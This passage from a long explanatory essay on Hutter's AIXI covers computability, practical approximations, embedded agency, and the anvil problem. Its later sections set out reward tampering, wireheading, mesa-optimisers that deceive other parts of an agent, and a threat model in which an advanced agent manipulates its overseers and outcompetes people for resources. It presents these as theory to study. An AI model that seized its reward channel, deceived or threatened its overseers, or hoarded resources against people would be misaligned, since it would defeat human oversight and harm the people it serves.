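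The same paper proposes a weaker goal. Its agent, Mentee, uses Bayesian reasoning to pursue reward but leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human. The mentor takes over with a probability that depends on how much the agent expects to learn. If the horizon is bounded, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of handing over control falls to zero. The value of this guarantee depends on how well the mentor performs, and the mentor must avoid disasters while exploring.

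### Is optimality under one's own prior enough?

The danger of exploration is a good argument in AIXI's defense. The agent that gave up on the lever was not asymptotically optimal, but an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually jump off the cliff. Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable that AIXI may at some point decide that more exploration isn't worth the risk.

Hutter had already suggested in 2003 that AIXI might be considered optimal by construction. Statisticians commonly use the word in a similar way when they call the Gittins index solution to a bandit problem optimal, although it is optimal only for a given prior. On this view, comparing AIXI with the informed agent, which knows the environment, measures how much harder a problem becomes when the environment is unknown, and AIXI's failure to match that agent does not count against it. Genewein and colleagues likewise call AIXI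 optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. They do not claim that it does best in every environment.

The heaven-and-hell example supports this view. No decision rule could guarantee success in both environments, so a theory of decision can only specify how to act well given what the agent believes, which is also all that Savage's theorem guarantees.

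But defending AIXI this way means giving up much of what Hutter originally hoped for. He described AIXI as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, and an agent that is optimal only relative to a prior is as biased as the prior. Hutter could reply that the choice of machine hardly matters for prediction once enough data have arrived, but the dogmatic prior shows that the same isn't true for action. Anyone who uses this defence therefore needs an independent reason to prefer some machines to others.

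One proposal is to accept a universal machine only if it and a standard reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do without a reference machine. He imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, where a move is more likely if the simulating program is shorter. He looked for a stable distribution that would show which machines are easiest to reach from all the others, but no such distribution exists.

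## Can the calculation be carried out, even approximately?

Two parts of AIXI's formula keep it from being computed in practice. The innermost sum covers every program that fits the past, which no algorithm can finish adding up. The maxima and averages around that sum form a tree of possible futures, which is finite if there is a last cycle but soon becomes too large to search. Only the sum is an obstacle in principle. If the environment is known and computable, and its probabilities add up to one, a program can find a policy arbitrarily close to the best, given enough time. With the universal mixture, a program can keep improving its estimates but cannot determine when they are good enough.

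### How far from computable is AIXI?

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) measures how far these problems are from being computable using the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems into levels of increasing difficulty. A problem is computable if some program stops with the answer. One level up are limit computable problems, such as calculating Solomonoff's predictions, for which a program's guesses eventually settle on the answer, but the program may never indicate that they have settled. At the next level, a program's guesses would settle only if it also had an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop.

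| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | Policy within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Informed agent, computable environment | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI, defined by the recursion | at most one level above limit computable | limit computable |
| AIXI, defined by the unfolded formula, no last cycle | at most two levels above | at most one level above |

*On the Computability of AIXI* shows that the two definitions of AIXI fall at the same levels of the arithmetical hierarchy if the lifetime is finite. AIXI is still not computable in that case. The policy for any single lifetime is a finite table, which some program contains, but no program can produce the right table for every lifetime it is given.

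AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal machine. Suppose some program could compute its actions. Then another program could run an environment that gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever once the agent does anything else. This environment is computable, so it has a positive weight $w$ in the mixture. AIXI learns the value of its own policy, so the reward it expects eventually falls below $w$. But deviating is worth at least $w$, because the environment has predicted every percept correctly and so has lost no weight. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes AIXI's actions.

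For some machines, no algorithm can compute even a nearly optimal policy. Leike and Hutter build a mixture that gives a large weight to an environment that behaves like the ordinary universal mixture until the observations spell out the number of some program. One action then brings a reward of 1/2 forever. The other brings a reward of 1 forever if that program eventually stops, and otherwise the percepts end. The values of the two actions differ by at least 1/8, so the choice of any agent that always stays within 1/9 of the best value would show whether the program stops. No algorithm can decide that for every program.

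The exact agent is harder to approximate than the nearly optimal one because two actions may have the same value. Suppose that after $n$ steps of calculation the estimated value is $0.6 + (-1)^n/n$ for going left and 0.6 for going right. Both estimates converge to 0.6, but which one is higher changes at every step, so a program that always picks the action with the higher estimate never settles. A fixed order for breaking ties does not help, because no finite number of steps shows that the values are equal. The program does settle if it switches only when the other action leads by more than 0.01. In this example it stops switching before the hundredth step. The margin can shrink as the agent ages, so that the agent's value still approaches the optimum.

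The paper's abstract states that AIXI is not limit computable, but its theorems prove less. They show that exact AIXI is at most one level above limit computable and that, for some machines, it is at least as hard as deciding whether programs stop, but a limit computable problem can be that hard too. The proof that ties between actions can make an agent not limit computable uses a specially built environment instead of the universal mixture.

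Leike and Hutter require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable, meaning that a program's successive approximations eventually converge to it, because ordinary computers cannot approximate anything that isn't. Nearly optimal AIXI passes this test, and so does an agent they derive from BayesExp, which explores enough to be weakly asymptotically optimal. But the test is weak, since Hutter had noted in 2003 that the convergence is extremely slow and of no direct practical use.

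### Limiting the length and running time of programs

The obvious remedy is to limit the mixture to programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps. The mixture is then computable. If there are $c$ possible combinations of action and percept in each cycle and the agent plans $n$ cycles ahead, Hutter finds that choosing one action takes a time of order

$$c^{\,n} \cdot 2^{\,l} \cdot t$$

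The first factor comes from the tree and the second from the mixture. With four combinations, 20 cycles and programs of up to 30 bits, the product is about $10^{21}$ times $t$.

Faster computers barely help. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. A decade of that growth would let this agent consider programs 33 bits longer, or plan about 17 cycles further ahead.

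Hutter rejected this design for another reason. It only outperforms agents that search the whole tree by brute force, and a chess program that does so in a reasonable time plays very badly. His alternative, AIXI*tl*, is a competition between complete policies. Each candidate is a program that prints two things in every cycle, an action and a number that rates its own prospects. The procedure is as follows:

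1. Go through every string of a given length $l_P$ and check whether it is a proof, in some fixed system of logic, that a particular program never overrates itself. This means that after every history, the program's number is no higher than the reward that its policy can expect under the universal mixture.
2. Keep the programs for which there is such a proof, and discard those longer than $l$ bits.
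3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for $t$ steps. If a program does not finish in time, set its number to zero.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest number.
5. Pass the next percept to all the programs and return to step 3.

Without the proofs, AIXI*tl* would always choose a program that printed the largest possible number. The proofs also let it work with lower bounds on values under the mixture, so it never has to evaluate the mixture itself. These bounds can come as close as one likes to the best value, because a program can approximate that value from below. Each candidate can plan in its own way, without a common search tree, and store its results for later cycles.

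Hutter proves that the winning rating is always at least as high as the rating that any program within the three limits would print, but this does not guarantee the highest reward. Suppose three policies are worth 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, but the highest ratings that can be justified for them are 0.5, 0.65 and 0.6. AIXI*tl* then follows the second policy, although the third is better. Hutter doubts that a sophisticated policy could act well without some process of justification, but concedes that this process may not translate into a good provable rating. A valid program may also have no proof of its validity, or only one that is too long. And because the winner can change in every cycle, a program may have to continue a plan that another began, which Hutter compares to taking over someone else's game of chess.

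Each cycle takes time of order $2^l \cdot t$. The search for proofs runs only once, but it takes time of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$, and $l_P$ is normally much larger than $l$ because a proof about a program has to describe that program. If programs are limited to $l = 50$ bits and $t = 10^6$ steps, a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would take about 19 minutes per cycle. With proofs of only $l_P = 200$ bits, the initial search would take about $2 \times 10^{39}$ years.

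Hutter's example of an encrypted message shows that the theory guarantees efficient use of information, but not of computing time. The public key determines the secret key, so a short program can decrypt the message by trying out factors. AIXI therefore needs very little information to learn decryption. AIXI*tl* needs just as little, but it would have to find the factors, which would take impractically long. The theory does reduce artificial intelligence to what Hutter calls "(mere) computational questions", but answering them is most of the work of building such a system.

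### A version that ran

Between 2009 and 2011, Veness and colleagues developed the first approximation of AIXI that a computer could run in practice. They replaced both the mixture and the tree.

For the mixture over programs they substituted a mixture over prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of the history from the bits just before it. Such a tree may look only at the last bit if that was a 1, for example, but one bit further back if it was a 0. For each pattern of recent bits that it distinguishes, the tree counts how often a 0 and a 1 came next. After $a$ 0s and $b$ 1s, it gives another 1 a probability of

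$$\frac{b + \tfrac12}{a + b + 1}$$

so one 0 and three 1s lead to a probability of 0.7.

The mixture contains every tree up to some depth $D$, and trees with longer descriptions have less weight. There are 26 trees of depth 3 or less and 458,330 of depth 5 or less, and the program used depths of up to 96. An algorithm called context-tree weighting can still compute the exact average over all of them. At each possible branching point, it averages the case where the tree stops there with the case where it branches on one earlier bit. A new bit changes only the points along a single path, so the work per bit is proportional to $D$. The trees' input includes the agent's actions, but the trees do not predict them.

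The program replaces the full expectimax calculation with **Monte Carlo tree search**, which samples possible futures from the mixture. It records the average total reward that followed each action, and it favours actions with high averages and actions it has rarely tried. When a sampled future goes beyond the tree built so far, the program picks random actions until the horizon. It also updates the mixture's weights within each sampled future, so the benefit of learning something counts towards an action's value. As the number of samples grows, the estimates converge to the expectimax values.

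One test used a grid of 16 squares, with four possible moves and two possible percepts per cycle. A full search 12 cycles ahead would have to examine about 69 billion futures, but the program sampled only 500.

The nine test domains were three mazes or grids, two versions of a problem about a tiger, tic-tac-toe, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, a three-card version of poker, and a version of the arcade game Pacman in which the player sees only part of the maze. In the simpler tiger problem, one door hides a tiger and another hides a pot of gold. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the door with the gold, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 for listening, which gives the tiger's correct position with probability 0.85. After hearing the tiger once, the agent can expect −6.5 from opening the other door. If it hears the tiger on the same side twice, it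 can expect about 6.7. The agent has to learn these rules from experience, then plan to spend several cycles listening before it opens a door.

Veness and colleagues compared their program with two others that learn a model of their environment, U-Tree and Active-LZ. They let each program learn, then measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles without exploration. Their program matched or outperformed the other two in every domain used for the comparison. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and U-Tree became too slow for long runs.

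The program lacked two of AIXI's central abilities. It could not rely on planning to explore, because it planned only 2 to 12 cycles ahead and the benefits of exploration often come later than that. Veness and colleagues therefore made it take some actions at random. In poker, more than a third of its moves were still random after 10,000 cycles. Its memory was also short. A cycle of Pacman takes 26 bits, so a tree of depth 96 covers less than four cycles. In that game the program planned four moves ahead and could not use anything it had observed more than a few moves earlier, such as the layout of a distant corridor.

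Veness and colleagues support the design by extending Hutter's theorem on self-optimizing policies. Their extension covers countable classes of environments in which the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles and no mistake is permanent. They acknowledge that applying this result to their program is not fully rigorous, because the program's mixture is not countable.

### Predicting one's own actions

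Instead of working out the best future actions, an agent can predict what it will actually do. Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. Kim and Lee describe how it combines the usual mixture $\xi$ over environments with a second mixture, $\zeta$, over policies. The agent's own past actions determine the weights in $\zeta$. Its next action is

$$a = \arg\max_a V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(ha)$$

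where $V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(ha)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. There is only one maximum, over the present action.

The fishing pond shows how this can lead to good long-term behaviour. For a fisher who has always fished, a low pond is worth 2 and a full one 5.5. The fisher predicts that this habit will continue, and so values fishing in a low pond at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and waiting at 0.5 × 5.5 = 2.75. So the fisher waits. After waiting repeatedly, the fisher comes to predict waiting whenever the pond is low, and the value of a low pond rises to 3 and that of a full one to 6. In a low pond, waiting is then worth 3 and fishing 2.5, so the new habit is stable, and it is the best policy.

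Self-AIXI removes the search for the best action at every point in the tree, but it still has to average over possible percepts, and the mixtures are as hard to compute as before.

According to Kim and Lee, the original proof of Self-AIXI's long-run optimality rests on unjustified assumptions. One concerns how the agent values actions outside its usual behaviour, about which it gets little evidence. They therefore have the agent take a random action with a small probability $\tau$ in each cycle. Every short sequence of actions then keeps a positive probability, so the agent's predictions must also become accurate for short departures from its usual behaviour. They prove that if the true environment is in $\xi$ and the agent's own policy is in $\zeta$, the agent's value eventually stays within some $\varepsilon$ of the best, where $\varepsilon$ depends on $\tau$.

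### Predicting returns instead of percepts

Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, replaces the environments in the mixture with rules for predicting returns. Here the **return** of an action is the discounted sum of rewards over the next $H$ cycles, rounded to one of $M$ levels. In each cycle, AIQI picks an action at random with probability $\tau$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted return.

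The agent does not know the return of an action until $H$ cycles later. Kim and Lee solve this problem with $N$ separate mixtures that take turns, where $N$ is at least $H$. With $H = 3$ and $N = 5$, for example, the mixture that makes the prediction for cycle 21 learns from the returns of cycles 1, 6, 11 and 16. The last of these returns depends on rewards up to cycle 18, which the agent has already received.

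For any $\varepsilon$, these numbers can be set so that AIQI's value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best in every environment of the class. For example, if values lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, AIQI eventually stays within 0.1 of the best with 1,000 levels, 104 mixtures, returns over 66 cycles and one random action in a thousand cycles. Like other agents with guarantees of this kind, AIQI keeps exploring and so risks destroying itself.

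The guarantee also assumes that each mixture contains the correct rule for predicting the agent's returns. These returns depend on the agent's later actions, which in turn depend on the mixtures. One known way to meet this condition uses a reflective oracle, an uncomputable device designed for such circular cases. Dropping the model of the environment therefore does not make the ideal agent computable.

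AIQI can also fail where AIXI succeeds. If AIQI learns from the records of a driver who gets lost on every motorway, it predicts poor returns from taking the motorway and avoids it, even if it could have found the way itself. AIXI would use the same records to learn about the roads, then plan its own route. Kim and Lee prove that in some classes of environments AIXI can learn to act optimally from another agent's history, while AIQI does not learn to act even approximately optimally.

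### What a pretrained predictor can replace

Large neural networks trained to predict text have since done much harder tasks than playing Pacman. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that constructed a proof of blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and one that translated 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks. These networks do not enumerate programs, but there is a mathematical reason to compare their predictions with those of a Bayesian mixture.

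Suppose each training sequence comes from a source $\nu$ that occurs with frequency $w_\nu$. The network states a probability $q$ for the next symbol and receives the logarithmic penalty described earlier. The average penalty is lowest when

$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu(x_{<t})\,\nu(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

If half of the training sequences contain only 1s, a quarter alternate and a quarter come from a fair coin, the best possible network assigns a probability of 33/34 to another 1 after three 1s. Bayes' rule gave the same probability earlier for these three hypotheses, but the network can reach it without storing a list of hypotheses or their weights.

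This makes a trained network a plausible substitute for the induction half of AIXI, but not for the universal prior. The weights in its mixture come from the training data instead of the lengths of programs. Adding data, as Genewein and colleagues suggest, makes the mixture broader but not universal. Any network that runs on an ordinary computer is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it. Real training also stops short of the lowest possible penalty, and the result does not show how large the remaining errors are on unfamiliar sequences.

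Planning, the other half of the calculation, still has to be approximated. A network trained on human writing can predict what a person would do next, but that may not be the best action. To choose better actions, a system needs some estimate of their consequences. It could sample possible futures from the network, as Veness and colleagues did with their mixture, or learn to predict returns, as AIQI does.

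Planning also places greater demands on a predictor. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0.5, and the errors in their estimated values are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten will be about 0.15 too high. A planner that picks the highest estimate tends to choose actions whose estimated values are too high. The agent can correct these errors through experience, but only after it has acted on them.

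## What does the theory assume about the agent's place in the world?

Any approximation of AIXI has to run on a physical computer that is part of the world the agent acts on, but AIXI itself has no body. In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are two machines with private work tapes. The environment can return good or bad percepts, but it cannot read the agent's calculations, change its memory or switch it off.

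Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate. The agent's actions depend on its percepts, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. AIXI is usually compared to someone playing a video game, who sees the game only on a screen and affects it only by pressing buttons.

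Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, name this player Alexei and contrast him with Emmy, who is inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei is a **dualistic** agent and Emmy is an **embedded** one. Emmy has no clearly defined channels for input and output. She is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she consists of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant divide the resulting difficulties into four areas:

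- **Decision theory** concerns what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself a fact about the world.
- **Embedded world-models** concern how an agent can represent a world larger than itself.
- **Robust delegation** concerns how an agent can make sure that its future self, or a successor it builds, will pursue its goals.
- **Subsystem alignment** concerns how to keep the parts of an agent from working against the whole.

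AIXI faces none of these difficulties, because each part of its formula takes something for granted:

| Part of the formula | What it presupposes | Problem area |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over present actions | A fixed list of actions, and a policy that nothing can overwrite | Decision theory |
| Sum over programs | The true environment is one of the candidates | Embedded world-models |
| Maxima over later actions | The future agent will carry out the plan | Robust delegation |
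| Sum of rewards | Rewards arrive through a channel that the agent cannot alter | Robust delegation |
| The calculation as a whole | The agent has no parts with aims of their own | Subsystem alignment |

The match is loose, since Demski and Garrabrant regard the four areas as aspects of a single problem.

### Choosing from outside

To take a maximum over actions, an agent needs a list of actions and a value for each. Alexei can get both by treating the game as a function from button presses to pictures. For a physical agent, even what belongs on the list is unclear. A computer also affects its surroundings by drawing power and giving off heat, which would not normally be listed among its actions.

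The values are a deeper problem. Emmy will take only one action, and if she understands herself well enough, she may know in advance which one. To work out what would follow from some other action $a$ by ordinary conditional probability, she would then have to divide by the probability of $a$, which is zero. AIXI avoids this because its candidate environments take actions as inputs rather than assigning them probabilities.

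Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how badly an agent can go wrong when it reasons about itself as part of the world. An agent can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own program and the program of its small universe. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$". If it proves such a statement with $x$ larger than $y$, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

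But the agent takes the 5 if it has enough time to search. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. If there is a proof of $P$, the agent finds it and takes the 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent does not take the 10.
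3. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true, and the agent can prove this about itself.
4. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, whoever can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true can also prove $P$.

So the proof exists, and the agent acts on it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that nobody has a good general account of what "if I took the 10" means for an agent that can prove it won't, though they do not expect intelligent machines to make this particular mistake.

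Occasional random actions help, because the agent can then observe what happens when it takes the 10. But the agent learns only the effects of acting unpredictably. For example, if an interviewer for a security guard job can read an applicant's source code, a theft that occurs only as a rare random experiment might go unpunished, but an applicant with a settled disposition to steal would not be hired.

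The right answer is obvious to whoever poses the problem, because they have already divided the universe into an agent and everything else, and can try out different agents in the same position. Hutter's formula depends on the same division, but an agent embedded in the world would have to make that division itself.

### A world that contains the agent

**Realizability**, or a **grain of truth** in game theory, is the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An embedded agent can hardly satisfy this assumption in full detail, because a complete model of the world would include a complete model of the agent, which alone would be as large as the agent.

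Prediction can still work without this assumption, since the universal mixture's total penalty is never much larger than that of any computable predictor. But the agent's beliefs may still be poor. Suppose a mixture gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one that each bit has a 70 per cent chance of being a 1 and the other that it has a 30 per cent chance. The bits come from a fair coin, so neither hypothesis is true. Each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 7/3, and each 0 divides them by 7/3. When the 1s are ahead by ten, the mixture favours the first hypothesis by about 4,800 to 1. When the 0s are ahead by ten, it favours the second by as much. With probability 1, it switches between these two near-certainties forever, even though its total penalty never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than one bit.

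There is no comparable guarantee for actions. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the existing results on AIXI's optimality all require realizability, and they say they don't know whether AIXI would do well without it.

Hutter's candidates include every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable. Its absence from its own hypotheses does no harm as long as everything else in the world is computable, because the formula supplies its actions from outside. The problem arises when something else in the world works as AIXI does or depends on how AIXI works. For example, the candidates exclude a world with a second AIXI whose moves affect what the first one perceives, and a world with a device that predicts AIXI's actions exactly.

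If the last cycle is fixed, the exclusion is not absolute, because a program can store the other agent's policy as a finite table. For thirty cycles with two possible actions and two possible percepts in each, that table has about a billion entries. Unless the table has a much shorter description, the program's weight in the mixture is roughly $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, and the agent would need an enormous amount of evidence to assign it a substantial probability.

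Replacing AIXI with a computable agent does not remove the difficulty. If two agents each predict the other by running the other's program, neither ever finishes. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who both want to win cannot both predict each other's moves with certainty, because whoever foresaw a loss would play something else. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes the related point that other agents form beliefs about the agent in order to predict it. To model them accurately, the agent has to model itself as they see it. (One remedy, which uses reflective oracles, enlarges the class of hypotheses until it includes such agents.)

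Emmy also doesn't know everything that her hypotheses imply, whereas AIXI does because of its mixture. She might have the correct laws of physics and still be unable to work out what they predict for tomorrow. She then can't use Bayes' rule to work out how much weight to move, because the rule requires the probability that each hypothesis gave to what she saw.

A defender of AIXI can answer that no one meant it to describe a real machine. Genewein and colleagues, for example, use it as a "theoretically well understood" fixed point for discussing systems that fall short of it. Demski and Garrabrant agree that a theory can be valuable even if nobody could run it, but they object that AIXI idealises the wrong thing. It shows what a real agent approximates when it updates beliefs over a good enough set of hypotheses, but an embedded agent also has to solve problems of a different kind.

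Whether this matters depends on the task. The dualistic picture seems close enough for an agent that forecasts weather or plays chess against a program that doesn't model how its opponent thinks, and more computing power brings such an agent nearer to the ideal. But when other parts of the world can predict or alter the agent, adding computing power doesn't reduce the error.

### A future self that follows the plan

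The recursion assumes that the agent will choose the best later actions, because it includes their value in the value of the current action. In the earlier investment example, taking was worth 0.7 in total, and investing was worth 0.86 because the agent could see the signal before choosing between left and right. But investing might also send a surge through the agent's computer that makes it go right in the next cycle, whatever it has calculated. Going right always yields 0.3, so investing would then actually be worth only 0.3.

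The recursion still gives 0.86. Even the informed agent invests, because $\mu$ only describes how percepts depend on actions, and a step to the left would still give a reward of 1 after a good signal. The agent goes right and receives 0.3, as $\mu$ predicts for that action. If the whole episode repeats, it invests again, expecting this time to go left. It never uses its past actions as evidence about its future ones, so it loses 0.4 every episode. Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own actions, could discover that it always goes right after investing, and would then take instead of investing.

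Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between relying on one's future self and building a successor. In both cases the later agent should be more capable than the present one, or there is little point in learning or building. The present agent therefore has to trust decisions it cannot predict, much as a driver plans the route to a new city but not every turn of the wheel. AIXI doesn't need this trust, because it can already calculate everything it will do after every possible history.

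Formal attempts to describe this trust face two problems. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts whatever its own reasoning proves ends up with inconsistent beliefs, again because of Löb's theorem. The agent could instead trust its future self without any such reason, but then it can put a task off forever, always confident that it will do it later. The agent with the moving window procrastinated forever because its preferences kept changing, whereas this kind of trust can cause the same behavior even when preferences stay fixed.

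### An agent made of parts

AIXI's formula is a single calculation, and only the agent as a whole has a goal. A physical agent has to divide its work among parts. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a design in which one part forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to judge its own performance. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, deceiving the first may be easier for it than performing well.

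Such conflicts can also arise by accident. When a problem is too hard to solve directly, a system may search through many possible programs for one that performs well. The program it selects may itself be an optimiser with its own goal. Demski and Garrabrant call such a program a **mesa-optimiser**. For example, a search for programs that help make pizza might select one whose goal is to knead dough. The difference between the two goals may not show until circumstances change.

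In AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, programs compete to choose the agent's actions. Each program rates its own prospects, and the one with the highest rating wins. A program could win by inflating its rating if Hutter did not require a proof that it never overrates itself.

### The anvil problem

Critics of AIXI often illustrate the dualistic assumption with an anvil. Suppose AIXI controls a robot, and an anvil hangs over the computer that runs AIXI. The agent can see the computer, but nothing in the formula connects that computer to the agent's own thinking. The agent might drop the anvil out of curiosity, or for a small reward, without understanding that this would end its thinking.

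The standard reply is that the agent doesn't need to understand the connection, only to have a candidate environment in which the rewards stop once the anvil has fallen. The universal mixture contains many of these. Some return zero rewards forever, and others return no further percepts, which is equivalent if rewards are never negative.

How much protection this gives depends on the weight of such candidates. Let $p$ be the weight of those in which rewards stop. In the rest, life goes on as before. The agent earns 0.6 per cycle, has $n$ cycles left, and would receive 1 instead of 0.6 in the cycle in which it drops the anvil. Dropping it is worth $1 + 0.6(1-p)(n-1)$ and leaving it alone is worth $0.6n$, so the agent drops the anvil if

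$$p < \frac{2}{3(n-1)}$$

With ten cycles left, the agent leaves the anvil alone if $p$ is above 0.074. With a thousand cycles left, the threshold falls to one in 1,500. If the shortest program that predicts the end of rewards is ten bits longer than its rival, and these are the only two candidates, $p$ is just under 0.001. The agent then spares the computer with 1,000 cycles left but crushes it with 500.

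The agent cannot learn the danger from its own destruction, but it can watch what happens to other machines. A general law that computers stop working when crushed probably has a shorter description than the same law with an exception for one computer. But to apply the law to the agent, a program must also specify which computer the percepts come from. So an experienced AIXI with a reasonable universal machine would probably avoid the anvil, while a newly started one might not.

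Hutter made much the same concession in 2003. A robot that begins to malfunction earns less reward, so it will learn to maintain itself as it tries to maximise its reward. But some failures come without warning. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, earning no more reward, before it has learned to recharge. Hutter concluded that an autonomous robot cannot start from scratch and must have some built-in ability to survive, which "may not be that rudimentary at all". Animals have reflexes, innate behaviour, internal rewards tied to the condition of their organs, and in some species a protected childhood.

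This is a sensible answer for an engineer, but it weakens the claim that the universal prior makes special knowledge unnecessary. It also covers only damage that shows up in the percepts. An anvil that only dents the computer may be worse for the theory than one that destroys it. If the dent changes which actions the agent chooses, as the surge did, the agent can have a perfect model of how its percepts depend on its actions and still be wrong about what it will do. The agent would make better decisions if it believed a false candidate in which going left no longer brings reward after a surge, but no percept would be evidence for that candidate over the true one.

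### Interfering with the reward

AIXI maximises the expected sum of its rewards, whatever causes them. Its designers might reward it by pressing a button whenever it does something they like, hoping it will learn what they want. Demski and Garrabrant object that taking control of the button is a better way to maximise reward, a problem known as **wireheading**. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) reviews arguments that agents like AIXI would seek power without limit, including power over people, to control their rewards.

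An agent may be able to reach such a channel even if none of its actions seems to lead there. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning (2019)* cites a 2014 demonstration in which a player makes the video game Super Mario World run arbitrary code. So the player in the dualistic comparison can rewrite the game even with only a controller.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne make a general argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Cohen explains it in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number from the camera's image and gives it to the agent as its reward. The box removes the problem of measuring what people want,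 so anything that still goes wrong has another cause.

The agent has to learn what its reward depends on. One hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box. Another is that it equals the number the camera records. Both fit every past reward, so experience has not changed their relative weights. The agent can test which hypothesis is right by holding a sign that reads "1" in front of the camera.

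Suppose the box shows 0.6, and making the sign lowers that number by 0.01 for one cycle. The sign brings a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle if the camera hypothesis is true, and loses the agent 0.01 once if the box hypothesis is true. With $n$ cycles left, the sign is worth making if the camera hypothesis has more than $1/(40n)$ of the weight of the box hypothesis. With a thousand cycles left, this threshold is 1/40,000, so under the universal prior the agent makes the sign even if the camera hypothesis needs a program 15 bits longer than the box hypothesis does. With a million cycles left, it does so even if the program is 25 bits longer.

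The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne rests on six assumptions, here in simplified form:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human would.
2. It is likely to weigh the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It is unlikely to have a large initial bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing one hypothesis against the other costs little, whichever is true.
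5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably bring it about.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.

AIXI meets the first two almost by construction. Whether it meets the third depends on the universal machine and on what the agent has seen. For example, an agent that has only seen chess positions would need many extra bits to describe a computer that simulates chess and a memory cell that holds the score. The fourth is doubtful for an agent that looks only a few cycles ahead, because even a brief experiment takes up much of the future it cares about. The last two concern how much an agent could achieve against human resistance, and no theorem about AIXI settles that.

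If all six assumptions hold, the agent would keep gathering resources to protect the sign, because someone might take it away and more resources can always make that a little less likely. The University of Oxford summarises the paper's conclusion as a prediction that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving them none for growing food.

Some researchers object that a system trained with rewards need not end up pursuing reward. This objection may limit how far the argument applies to trained systems, but it does not affect the argument about AIXI, whose goal is reward by definition.

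In 2003, Hutter expected sufficiently intelligent agents to manipulate or threaten the humans who reward them, and regarded this as a general problem of successful AI. Where the rewards serve the agent's survival and there are no people to manipulate, he thought that AIXI might hack its reward directly but would probably resist, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. This reasoning holds only if the hack is bad for the agent's survival. An agent with 1,000 cycles left and a reward of 0.6 per cycle would collect 600 in total. If it raises its reward to 1 per cycle, it loses only if it then survives for fewer than 600 cycles. If it also secures its power supply, it might live longer than it would have without the hack.

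Cohen and colleagues try to remove the incentive. Their agent, like Mentee, relies less and less on a human mentor. Under a formal assumption that they examine empirically, the agent eventually learns that interfering with the outside world has no effect on its reward.

Under Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss, the agent maximises the value of each plan's predicted outcome, judged by its present standard, instead of the reward it expects to receive. In the example, the box itself would in effect rate the plan with the sign, and would give it 0.59, so the agent would leave the camera alone. Replacing rewards with a utility function over histories would not be enough, because the sign also changes the observations in the history.

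Dewey's agent needs a standard of value, and nobody has a device that supplies one. The agent could learn the standard from people, but it would then have to reliably identify people and what they want. Even if it succeeded, it might have a reason to make human wishes easier to satisfy, for example by giving everyone a drug that makes them want only the drug.

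## Does the theory treat the agent's own actions as evidence?

AIXI's choice of an action never changes its beliefs, because its candidate environments take actions as inputs. This is harmless if nothing outside the agent is correlated with how it decides. But an embedded agent may deal with people who have read its program, or with copies of itself. Its choice is then evidence about facts that the choice cannot influence.

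### Newcomb's problem

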